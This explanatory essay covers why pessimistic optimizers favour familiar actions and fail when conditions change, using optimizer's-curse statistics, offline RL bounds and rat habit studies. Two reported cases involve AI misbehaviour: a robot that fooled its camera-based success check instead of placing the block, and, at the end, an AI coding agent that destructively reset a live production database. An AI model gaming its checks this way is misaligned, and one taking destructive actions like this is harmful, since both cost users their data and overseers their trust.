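# Why familiar or status-quo actions can still cause harm when conditions change

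## How pessimistic optimization comes to prefer familiar actions

Pessimistic optimization is a family of methods for using past data to choose actions. Such a system estimates how well each available action will do, lowers the estimate where data are thin, and chooses the action with the highest adjusted estimate. The adjustment guards against flukes, since an action tried only a few times can look excellent by luck. Some AI safety proposals use the same method to steer a system toward actions with a long record, on the view that something people have done thousands of times is unlikely to do great damage now. This is reasonable up to a point, but a long record is evidence about the conditions under which it accumulated, and the same action can have quite different effects once those conditions change.

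### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Designers can rarely measure what they want a system to achieve, so the system optimizes a measurable score instead, called a *proxy*. For example, a hospital that wants its patients to recover might use readmissions as a proxy. The system has to estimate the score each action would bring, and every estimate has some error.

The system picks the option with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it has overestimated. If it chose at random, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option should on average fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean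 zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty options, the highest estimate averages about 2.04.

The effect also goes by the name of winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two ways of measuring it, as the gap between the winning estimate and the best true mean on offer, or as the gap between the winning estimate and the winner's own true mean. (In the three-option example the two are equal, because every option is worth the same.)

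The curse can be large in practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the placement of refugees in cities where they are likely to find work, in a setting where no placement policy can beat random assignment. A common evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes, still yielded estimated employment gains of around 60%, all of them spurious. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The paper criticizes the evaluation method, and researchers who had published such estimates have since developed ones that don't rely on the model, to support the gains more reliably. The usual reassurances about the model did not help. As Bastani and colleagues explain, a model can be accurate and stable on historical data and still err badly on the data that a different policy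 produces.

### The lower confidence bound

Chance affects an action's average score more when the action has been tried fewer times. Suppose every trial either succeeds or fails. One action has a true success rate of 0.80 and has been tried 10,000 times, while twenty others each have a true rate of 0.75 and have been tried only 100 times. Over 100 trials, chance typically moves the observed rate about 0.04 above or below the true rate. The highest observed rate among the twenty will therefore be about 0.83, and in roughly nine cases out of ten, at least one of them will outscore the better action.

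A *lower confidence bound* removes most of this advantage. It is an estimate of an action's value minus a penalty that is larger the fewer trials the action has had. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard version is

$$\text{bound} = \hat{\mu} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the action's average score in the data, $n$ is its number of trials, and $\delta$ is the chance of error that the user will tolerate. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from the true mean. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the two-sided form, with 2/δ in place of 1/δ, because it covers errors in both directions. A pessimist worries only about estimates that are too high. Since $n$ sits under a square root, halving the penalty takes four times as many trials.

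Take δ = 0.05, so that ln(1/δ) is about 2.996, and compare two actions:

- The familiar action has a mean of 0.80 from 10,000 trials. Its penalty is √(2.996/20,000), or 0.012, and its bound is 0.788.
- The unfamiliar action has a mean of 0.85 from 100 trials. Its penalty is √(2.996/200), or 0.122, and its bound is 0.728.

A system that ranks actions by their means chooses the unfamiliar one, 0.85 against 0.80. A system that ranks them by their lower confidence bounds chooses the familiar one, 0.788 against 0.728. The second method is called *pessimism over actions*. An action is "familiar" here if it appears many times in the data behind its estimate. The unfamiliar action may really be better, and if its mean held steady at 0.85, its lower bound would overtake the familiar action's on its 387th trial. Until then the pessimistic system will not choose it, which is the drawback of guarding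 against an action among the twenty whose mean is high only by luck.

Smith and Winkler proposed another correction, a Bayesian one that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives that expectation more weight when there is less data. This can raise or lower an estimate based on little data, whereas a lower confidence bound can only lower it and therefore favors actions people have already taken often.

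### Learning from a fixed record

The preference for familiar actions matters most where a system cannot test new ones. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) from a fixed record of past decisions and results, without new trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the standard reasons for using it: a hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a central bank cannot experiment with interest rates.

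Overestimating an action can cause more error in a sequence of choices than in a one-off choice. Many algorithms value an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action available next, so overestimating an untried action also raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it. An algorithm limited to a fixed dataset can't try the action and correct the estimate. Rawat reports an experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard algorithms trained this way did worse than the mediocre agent whose behaviour had produced the data.

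The usual remedy is the same subtraction as before, now for each pair of situation $s$ and action $a$:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated long-run value of taking the action in that situation, and Γ is a penalty that is larger where there is less data. In one version that Rawat describes, Γ shrinks with the square root of the number of times that situation and action occur together in the record, as in the two-action example.

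Some methods instead restrict which actions the learner can choose. The version of batch-constrained Q-learning for a short list of actions keeps an action only if its estimated frequency in the record is at least a set fraction of the most common action's. If that fraction is 0.3 and people took the most common action half the time, the method excludes any action they took less than 15% of the time, however good it looks. Jiang and Xie describe the general principle as "staying within the current data distribution" and prove that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy the data cover well.

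### What can differ between the record and the world

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the system acts. The term covers several kinds of change, and pessimism over actions responds to them differently.

One is the arrival of *new situations*. A policy that departs from the behaviour in the record soon reaches situations the record hardly covers. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose a policy learns from correct examples and errs in 1% of situations like those examples. The best guaranteed limit on its expected mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions, so over 100 decisions it allows a mistake at practically every step, rather than the single mistake that a 1% error rate suggests. This is because an early mistake can lead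 to situations where the 1% figure no longer applies, and the policy may keep erring until the end. If the trainers can also supply correct answers for the situations the policy reaches, the limit falls to roughly one mistake.

With *changed consequences*, the same action in what looks like the same situation leads to different results. A cook lights a gas stove every morning for years, until one night gas leaks and the next morning's match causes an explosion. The theory of offline learning normally assumes this cannot happen. Jiang and Xie, for example, assume that the same probabilities, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, describe what follows action $a$ in situation $s$ both in the record and later when the system acts. After the leak, $s$ and $a$ look the same as before, but a different $P'$ has replaced $P$, and the cook's thousands of mornings are all evidence about $P$.

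*The proxy can also stop tracking what is wanted*. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page of research problems about AI systems built for limited tasks, relays a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had demonstrated a task (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter remembers it), trained a robot to recognize success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognize as success. The robot held the block where it looked slotted on camera but was actually far away. The camera view had matched the block's real position in the demonstrations, but it no longer did once the robot was optimizing the view. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

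Pessimism handles new situations better than other kinds of change, provided the system counts trials by situation as well as by action. A new situation has few trials, so the penalties are high. When an action's consequences change, or a proxy no longer tracks its purpose, the counts stay the same, so the penalty for a well-sampled action stays small.

### The case for familiar means

Preferring familiar actions can still be reasonable. The best-developed form of this preference in AI safety is *conservative planning*, which Arbital describes as making plans that resemble previously approved plans or the ways things already happen in the world. If asked for a burrito, a conservative planner would cook one rather than assemble it with nanotechnology, even if it could do both, unless the task required nanotechnology.

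A system can also interpret its goal conservatively. Someone who sees that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not might guess "all odd numbers". A more conservative guess is "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", which is still simple but includes far fewer unchecked numbers. A system that defines its category this narrowly after seeing twenty good burritos will make another much like them, even if nobody thought to show it a poisoned burrito labeled "bad".

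This last point is the main attraction, because designers cannot list every hazard. When people have taken an action 10,000 times, they have had 10,000 chances to notice its side effects, and they have usually learned to live with them. Kitchens have ventilation, for example, and cooks know not to leave the gas on. A new method has no such history, and a clever optimizer searching among new methods is likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reasons. Preferring familiar actions is therefore an easy way to screen out dangers nobody has identified. The system need not reject every unfamiliar action, since Arbital suggests that it could flag the unusual steps of a plan and ask its users about them. Experiments in offline reinforcement learning also lend pessimism some support.

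One commenter on the same page questions how well conservative generalization addresses the problem, and notes that a conservative system would remain at a significant disadvantage against one without the restriction. This objection leaves open whether the familiar actions are as harmless as they look.

### From "often tried" to "low impact"

Arbital lists conservatism and low impact as separate problems. A low-impact system tries to avoid large bad effects partly by avoiding large effects of any kind. For example, it would fill a cauldron without building a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood the neighbourhood. The distinction is right because the number of times an action has been tried does not measure the size of its effect. Opening a dam's floodgates every spring is familiar to the operators, but it raises the river downstream every time.

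Treating an often-tried action as low impact means assuming that the score reflects the effects people care about, that those effects have been small or at least tolerable so far, and that the action still has the same effects today. People who trust a long record usually have some grounds for the first two assumptions, but they can easily make the third without noticing. In the table below, the first two assumptions hold and only the third varies.

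| | Conditions unchanged | Conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar action** | Small penalty, and rightly so: the record describes what the action does now. | **Small penalty, though the record describes what the action used to do. This is the overlooked case.** |
| **Unfamiliar action** | Large penalty, which guards against a lucky estimate. | Large penalty, which deters the action because its record is thin and not because conditions have changed. |

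Pessimism over actions distinguishes between the rows of this table but not the columns. The bound depends on an average, a count and an error tolerance, so a change in the world doesn't affect it until new results come in. If the familiar action's true mean collapsed overnight while the unfamiliar action's stayed the same, their bounds the next morning would still be 0.788 and 0.728, and a pessimistic system would keep choosing the familiar action.

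## What a confidence bound measures, and why long experience delays correction

Pessimism over actions comes with a mathematical guarantee, and its proof shows where a change in the world can defeat it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, compared a pessimistic offline learner with the best policy anyone could follow in the same environment. They proved that, with high probability, the learner's shortfall is at most

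$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $V^{\pi^*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy, $V^{\hat\pi}$ is that of the learned policy, and $H$ is the number of decisions. The penalty for sparse data, Γ, must be large enough to cover the error in the learner's estimates. The expectation is over the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter. The learned policy's shortfall is at most twice the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

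With only one decision to make, the proof fits on a line. Write $\mu(a)$ for an action's true mean, $L(a)$ for its lower confidence bound, $\hat a$ for the action the system chooses and $a^*$ for the best one. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The chosen action is worth at least its bound, because the penalty covers any overestimate. Its bound is at least as high as the best action's, because the system picks the action with the highest bound. The best action's bound is at most two penalties below its true mean, because its average may be too low by as much as the penalty, Γ, and the system then subtracts Γ.

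Suppose that in the two-action example the unfamiliar action really is the better one, with a true mean of 0.85. Its penalty is 0.122, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 0.245. The system that picks the familiar action at 0.80 actually loses only 0.05. If the familiar action were the best one, the guarantee would allow a loss of just 0.024. (Strictly, the proof needs penalties that cover errors in both directions. The two-sided form that Jiang and Xie give would raise them by about a tenth.)

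This result is attractive because a badly sampled action that the best policy never takes adds nothing to the limit, however inaccurate its estimate. Jin and colleagues trace an offline learner's shortfall to three sources. The first is the optimizer's curse under another name, which pessimism removes. The second is imperfect optimization, which disappears if the learner always takes the action with the highest adjusted estimate. The third is uncertainty about the best policy itself, and they prove that no method can eliminate it for a standard class of problems.

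More data does reduce it. If the record covers the best policy's path well, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data a pessimistic learner needs to come within ε of the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the answer is proportional to

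$$\frac{H^4\,S\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible situations and $C$ measures how poorly the recorded behaviour covers what the best policy would do. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. As with the penalty itself, halving ε takes four times the data, but a designer with a large enough record can make the shortfall as small as desired.

### The premise that the world stays put

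All of this assumes, as offline learning usually does, that the probabilities behind the recorded data still hold where the learned policy will act. Jin and colleagues call this assumption *compliance*. Whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially, and need not have explored widely. Earlier work usually required the data to cover every situation and action reasonably well, so Jin and colleagues have a case for calling their assumption minimal.

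Changed consequences nevertheless violate this assumption, so the theorem remains true but no longer applies. If the familiar action's true mean falls to 0.30 while the unfamiliar action's stays at 0.85, the system still chooses the familiar action, whose bound is still 0.788. The step in the one-line proof that fails is the claim that the chosen action is worth at least its bound. The familiar action is now worth 0.55 less than the unfamiliar one, more than twice the maximum shortfall of 0.245 under the guarantee.

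The term "distribution shift" can be misleading here. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use it to mean a mismatch between the policy that gathered the data and the policy the learner wants to evaluate or follow, and they describe pessimism as a response to that mismatch. Both policies act in the same unchanging environment, so a claim that pessimism handles this kind of shift doesn't imply that it handles changes in the consequences of actions.

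### Sampling error and change

The error in an action's estimated value has two parts:

$$\hat\mu - \mu_{\text{now}} \;=\; (\hat\mu - \mu_{\text{then}}) \;+\; (\mu_{\text{then}} - \mu_{\text{now}})$$

*Sampling error* is the difference between the recorded average and the true mean when the trials were run, and it shrinks as the number of trials grows. *Change* is the difference between that earlier mean and the true mean now. More past trials don't reduce it, because they measure only the earlier mean.

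A lower confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. In the example, the bound of 0.788 means that the familiar action's true mean, averaged over the period of the record, was very probably above 0.788. That may well have been correct, but the bound now exceeds the current mean by 0.488, about 40 times the penalty of 0.012. A longer record increases this ratio. With a million past trials instead of 10,000, the penalty would be 0.0012, and the error would be about 400 times the penalty. The bound would describe the past mean more precisely, but a reader who applied it to the current mean would be more confident in a wrong value.

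A gradual change causes the same problem. Suppose the familiar action's mean fell steadily from 0.90 to 0.70 over the 10,000 trials. The average is still 0.80 and the penalty still 0.012, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials but not equal means. The bound applies to the average of those means. The current mean is 0.70, which is below the recorded average by about eight times the penalty.

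Statisticians who study drifting data make this split explicitly. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) bounds the error of an estimate from the most recent samples by the sum of a statistical error and a drift error. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives the rates at which they move. If the learner uses the last $r$ samples and the world can shift by at most Δ between one sample and the next, the limits are of the order

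$$\text{statistical error} \sim \sqrt{\nu/r}, \qquad \text{drift error} \sim r\Delta$$

where ν measures how complicated the candidate rules are. The statistical error falls as $r$ grows and the drift error rises, so beyond some point each additional old sample does more harm than good. (This is why some methods discard old data.) The penalty in a standard lower confidence bound contains only the falling part.

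Leaving out uncertainty about change is defensible when conditions are stable, and much of statistical learning theory does this by testing a method on the same distribution that supplied its training data. It is also hard to decide what term to add for change. A time-stamped record might show the slide from 0.90 to 0.70, but it can't show a collapse in the mean after the last trial. Any penalty for change therefore requires an outside assumption about how much conditions can shift.

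### How the error grows over a sequence of decisions

So far each decision has been independent of the others. When decisions come in a sequence, a change in what an action does can also alter every later situation, so a small change can have a large effect.

The standard tool for measuring this is the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. It takes two environments with the same situations and actions, runs the same policy in both, and limits the difference in total reward. Researchers mostly use it to compare a learned model with reality. It applies just as well when one environment is the world that produced the record and the other is the world of today. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version as

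$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ makes each step's reward count slightly less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps and the maximum total discounted reward is 100. The two environments' expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ at any step. Their probabilities for the next situation differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, summed over all possible next situations, so at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability has moved from some situations to others.

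An error in rewards is divided by $1-\gamma$, and an error in transitions by $(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the loss from transition error grows with the square of the effective horizon, and that reward error is mild by comparison. This is because a wrong reward causes a loss only at the step where it occurs, whereas a wrong transition can put the system in a bad situation for the rest of the run, and this can happen at every step.

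Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma overestimates large errors, because it lets the two environments go on diverging after there is nothing left to diverge. They track how much the two sets of probabilities still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, and this gives a limit that cannot be improved:

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

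With γ = 0.99 and no change in the rewards, the two limits compare as follows.

| Probability that moves at each step | Original limit (out of 100) | Lobel and Parr's limit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr's two-state example, with a machine added, illustrates the middle row. The machine earns one unit each time it runs and has a long record of never breaking. It has now worn enough that each run has a 1% chance of breaking it permanently. Someone watching a single run would almost certainly notice nothing, but the expected total has dropped from 100 to about 50. If the machine had instead started earning 0.99 per run and never broke, the total would have dropped by one.

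*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if a model's probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, its predictions about the state after $H$ steps are off by at most $H\varepsilon$, capped at 1. An error of 1% per step therefore allows an error of up to 50% after 50 steps. For the machine, the actual error is 39.5%, the chance that it has broken by then.

These are worst cases. A change can be harmless or even helpful, and many environments recover from a mistake. But a better proof will not rule out the worst case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as evidence that improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict well.

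Choosing a policy adds to the problem, because the system picks whichever policy looks best in the old environment. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's shortfall in the new environment is at most twice the limit for a single policy. The limit doubles because the chosen policy may do worse than the record implies and a policy the system passed over may do better.

Staying close to past behaviour does not help much when the environment has changed. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey splits the error in a policy's estimated value into two terms, one for the model's inaccuracy and one for the distance between the new policy and the policy that gathered the data. A cautious system can bring the distance to zero by doing exactly what people did before. After a change, though, the error from the model's inaccuracy remains, and it still grows with the square of the horizon.

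### How long correction takes

A system that sees the results of its own actions will eventually discover that the familiar action has gone bad. How soon depends on how much it already "knows". Suppose that it adds each new result to the old ones, averages everything, and recalculates the bound. After $m$ trials at the new rate of 0.30, the familiar action's bound is

$$\frac{8000 + 0.30\,m}{10000 + m} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2.996}{2(10000+m)}}$$

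The system switches when the familiar action's bound falls below the unfamiliar action's bound of 0.728. This takes about 1,390 trials, during which the familiar action fails 70% of the time. With a record of only 1,000 trials at the same 0.80 average, the system switches after 76 new trials.

| Past trials at 0.80 | Bound when the change happens | Further trials before the switch | Successes lost |
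|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.761 | 76 | about 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.788 | about 1,390 | about 760 |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | about 16,000 | about 8,800 |

(The last column compares the familiar action with the unfamiliar one on the assumption that the latter's true rate is 0.85. All the figures treat new results as arriving exactly at their average rate, so a real run would vary somewhat.)

The longer record delays the switch for two reasons. First, each new result changes the average less when there are more old results. For a very long record, where the penalty hardly matters, the average drops to 0.728 only after new trials equal to about 17% of the old ones. Second, the shorter record starts with a larger penalty, so it is closer to the point of switching. This second effect is why the delay grows 18-fold when the record grows only tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000 past trials.

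A smaller deterioration takes longer to detect. If the familiar action's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the system with 10,000 past trials needs about 18,700 more before it switches. It loses 0.15 of a success per trial, compared with 0.55 after the sudden fall to 0.30, but over so many more trials that the total loss is about 2,800 successes, nearly four times as large.

Meanwhile, the unfamiliar action's record stays at 100 trials because the system isn't using it. Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic learner's penalty is the bonus that exploring learners use, with its sign flipped. An exploring learner would add 0.122 to the unfamiliar action's average and try it at once. It would take more risks on ordinary days, but it would have current information about the alternative when the familiar action failed. The pessimistic learner doesn't try the alternative until the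 familiar action's average has fallen far enough.

A learner that discarded old results would correct itself sooner, but its estimates would be noisier while conditions were stable. More basically, a learner can correct itself only if it receives the results of its actions. An offline learner receives none, so it will choose the familiar action as readily on the ten-thousandth occasion after the change as on the first.

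Even prompt feedback comes too late for some failures. The cook with the leaking stove discovers the leak when the first match ignites the gas, and the explosion leaves no chance to try again.

### The same delay in habits

Psychologists studied a similar delay in animals long before offline reinforcement learning existed. Their main method is *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever and collect a food pellet from a magazine. They then make the pellets unappealing, either by feeding the rats their fill of them or by pairing them with illness. They return the rats to the lever and count the presses. No food arrives during this test, so a rat cannot learn from it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less must be combining two things it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets have become unattractive.

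After devaluation, rats with moderate training press much less, but rats with extensive training on a single lever and a single food keep pressing. Adams first found this, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, and a long series of studies replicated it. Psychologists call behaviour "goal-directed" if it adjusts to the new value and "habitual" if it doesn't.

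Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the pattern with a model in which two systems estimate the value of each action. One system has learned that pressing the lever delivers a pellet and that entering the magazine then obtains it. It calculates the value of pressing by following this chain to the end, so its estimate changes when the pellet's value changes. The other system stores a single number for each action, the long-run reward that the action has tended to bring. This number does not specify where the reward came from, so it does not reflect a change in the pellet's value until the rat presses the lever again and experiences the result.

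In the model, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training that is the estimate from search, which makes better use of limited data. A single experience of the pellet immediately updates its estimates for every action that leads there, whereas the stored values of earlier actions in the chain need more repetitions to reflect it. With long training, the stored values catch up. Daw and colleagues also assume that each step of search adds some error because search is demanding, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. The stored value of a lever press therefore eventually becomes the more certain estimate and controls behavior, so the simulated rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants.

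Lesion studies support the division into two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region associated with habits, learn the task fairly normally and remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, however, fail to adjust to devaluation even after moderate training.

In one respect, this closely resembles pessimism over actions. In both cases, repetition reduces a measure of uncertainty, low uncertainty determines what happens next, and the measure doesn't respond when the thing it describes changes. Feedback also plays the same role in both. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that extensively trained actions are insensitive to devaluation only in tests that withhold the outcome. A rat in such a test is like the offline learner, and a rat that gets the spoiled pellets is like the learner that sees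 its results and can correct itself.

The two mechanisms still differ. In the model of Daw and colleagues, uncertainty determines which system's estimate to use, and they note that the more reliable estimate is not necessarily the larger one. A lower confidence bound is used to choose between actions, and it lowers the estimated value of those with little data. Daw and colleagues also assume that the task can change, so older observations gradually lose relevance and uncertainty levels off above zero even after endless training, while the penalty in the bound keeps shrinking toward zero. This makes the model rat better prepared for a changing world than the pessimistic learner. Daw and colleagues predict that unexpected changes in the task should shift control back toward search, because relevant data become scarce again.

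Devaluation also differs from the two-action example in what changes. It leaves the lever's effect intact (pressing it would still bring a pellet) but lowers the pellet's value to the rat. The rat has usually experienced the new value directly, through illness or a full stomach, and part of its brain could use that knowledge if it controlled the behavior. In the two-action example, the familiar action has changed in a way that the learner's data don't reflect. A second system that searches through consequences would help such a learner only if that system had newer information about them.

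Long training does not always make rats insensitive to devaluation either. They stay sensitive when they can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. Entering the magazine, the last act before the food, also seems to stay sensitive, though Daw and colleagues call that evidence less persuasive. Their model reproduces both results. Having two actions and two foods spreads the same experience more thinly, which hurts stored values more than it hurts search, and an action next to the reward needs only a short search. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off*, from around 2011, offers another explanation for the shift to habits besides uncertainty, based on weighing the speed of habits against the accuracy of search.

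The effect of long training is harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported that participants who had eaten their fill of a snack pressed a button for it less after one day of training, but kept pressing after three days. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, many participants didn't adjust even after one day, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

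Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the snacks had not lost their appeal and that people were deliberately earning food to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Their 107 participants trained for either one day or three. Both groups cut back sharply on the response that now cost them money, and longer training did not make people significantly less responsive to the change. When the researchers sorted participants by how much they adjusted, 40 of the 52 who trained for three days fell into the more responsive cluster, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day, which is the reverse of what a habit account predicts. Participants who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more attractive, and some appeared to have misunderstood the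 instructions.

The experimenters still expect habits to appear when something hampers deliberate control. In other experiments, people responded habitually when they had to answer quickly but not when they had more time. Here, the experimenters told participants about the loss, and that one instruction was enough to override three days of practice in most of them. A pessimistic learner that ranks actions by averages and counts would have needed to lose the money many times before switching.

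## How the description of an action decides whether it counts as familiar

A lower confidence bound needs a count of past trials, so someone has to decide which past events were trials of the same action. The earlier examples started with 10,000 trials of the familiar action, as if this were already decided. But the same event can be described in many ways. When a programmer types a database command, we can describe the action as running a program, running that particular command, running it with certain options, or running it against a certain database. People may have run the command thousands of times but never against this database. Whether the action has a long record depends on which of these details the description includes.

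An insurer who wants to know a driver's chance of an accident can look at all drivers, at drivers of her age, or at drivers of her age with the same model of car. Each class has its own accident rate, and the insurer can't determine from the rates alone which class to use. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*.

### Ten thousand harmless runs

Suppose an organization has run a database command 10,000 times and it has never done any harm. If each run independently does harm with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all turn out harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

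$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n$ = 10,000, the bound is about 0.03%. (Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.2%. The formula here is tighter because it uses the fact that no run did harm.)

Suppose that 9,995 of those runs were on test databases that held nothing of value, and only 5 were on a live system. For someone about to run the command on a live system, the relevant $n$ is 5, and the bound is 45%. If none of the 10,000 runs were on a live system, $n$ is zero, the bound is 100%, and the record provides no evidence about live systems.

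The bounds of 0.03% and 45% are both correct. If the command did harm in 45% of its runs on live systems, and those runs remained 5 in every 10,000, the overall harm rate would be about 0.02%, which is within the 0.03% bound. But that bound applies to the mix of targets in the record. If the organization then gives the command to an AI agent that works only on live systems, the harm rate could rise from 0.02% to 45%, even though the command itself has not changed.

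The choice of description also determines which kind of distribution shift this is. If the system's description covers only the command, the move to a live database is a case of changed consequences, and the penalty stays small. If the description includes the target, the same move is a new situation, and the penalty is large. A better description can therefore turn a change that pessimism over actions misses into one that it handles. (This works only if the system can observe the detail that matters, and sometimes it can't.)

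A broad description causes a further problem when a system searches for the best-scoring option. Every variant that fits the description gets the same small penalty, so the system chooses among them by estimated score alone. It may well pick one that nobody has tried, and the penalty does not reduce the optimizer's curse among these variants.

### The cost of a narrow description

Adding detail to the description of an action can separate runs that differ in important ways, but it leaves fewer past runs in each class. Suppose an engineer records ten yes-or-no features of every run, such as whether the target was live, whether a recent backup existed, and whether other users were connected. These features divide the record into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes. If 10,000 accident-free runs are spread evenly, each class has about 10 of them, so the engineer cannot rule out an accident rate as high as about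 26% in any class at 95% confidence.

A real record would look worse than this, because most runs would fall into a few common classes and many classes would be empty. Lowering the bound to 1% in every class would take 299 harmless runs per class, or about 306,000 in all, and an eleventh feature would double that total. The 26% bound also applies only to a single class taken alone. For all 1,024 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to about 64%.

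| Class of runs | Harmless runs | 95% upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of the command | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| One of 4 equal classes (two features) | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| One of 1,024 equal classes (ten features) | about 10 | 26% |
| Live systems, if the record has 5 such runs | 5 | 45% |
| Live systems, if it has none | 0 | 100% |

With so little data in each class, a system that rejects any action with a high bound would reject almost everything. If the system must choose something and every option has about ten trials, every option gets about the same penalty. Subtracting the same amount from each estimate doesn't change their order, so the system still chooses the option with the highest average, even if that average is a fluke.

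One common piece of advice is to use the narrowest class that still has enough data. In the example, five live runs are not enough, so an engineer following this advice would go back to the full record and its reassuring 0.03%. The advice fails here because it defaults to the broad class whenever the narrow one has too little data.

Another compromise is to give the broad class partial weight, in the spirit of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. If each test run counts as a hundredth of a live run, the 9,995 test runs add the equivalent of about 100 live runs, and the bound for live systems drops from 45% to about 3%. But most of that reassurance depends on the figure of one hundredth, which has to come from another source because test runs cannot show how informative they are about live systems.

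An engineer who knows that the command erases whatever database it receives only has to check whether anyone needs the data in the target. If someone does, she can predict without any trials that running the command will destroy data they need. She also knows which details to use when grouping past runs, which she could not have learned from the counts alone.

Several accidents have happened because a person or a program treated an action as safe under a description that left out a detail its effect depended on. These accidents are not tests of pessimism over actions, because none of the systems involved computed a confidence bound.

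### A comparison that emptied a database

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an AI coding agent had wiped the live database of a web project. The agent had used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's *schema* (the definition of its tables and columns). Prisma's `migrate diff` command compares two versions of a schema and lists the differences, so it sounds read-only.

Sometimes one of the two versions is a folder of past changes, which Prisma has to replay to determine their combined result. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that this happens in a second, temporary database called the shadow database. Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself. Some hosting services don't permit that, so the developer has to supply the address of a database, and Prisma resets its contents before replaying the changes.

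The fullest press account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. The agent ran `migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of changes. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished because the outdated folder had no record of them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other copies.

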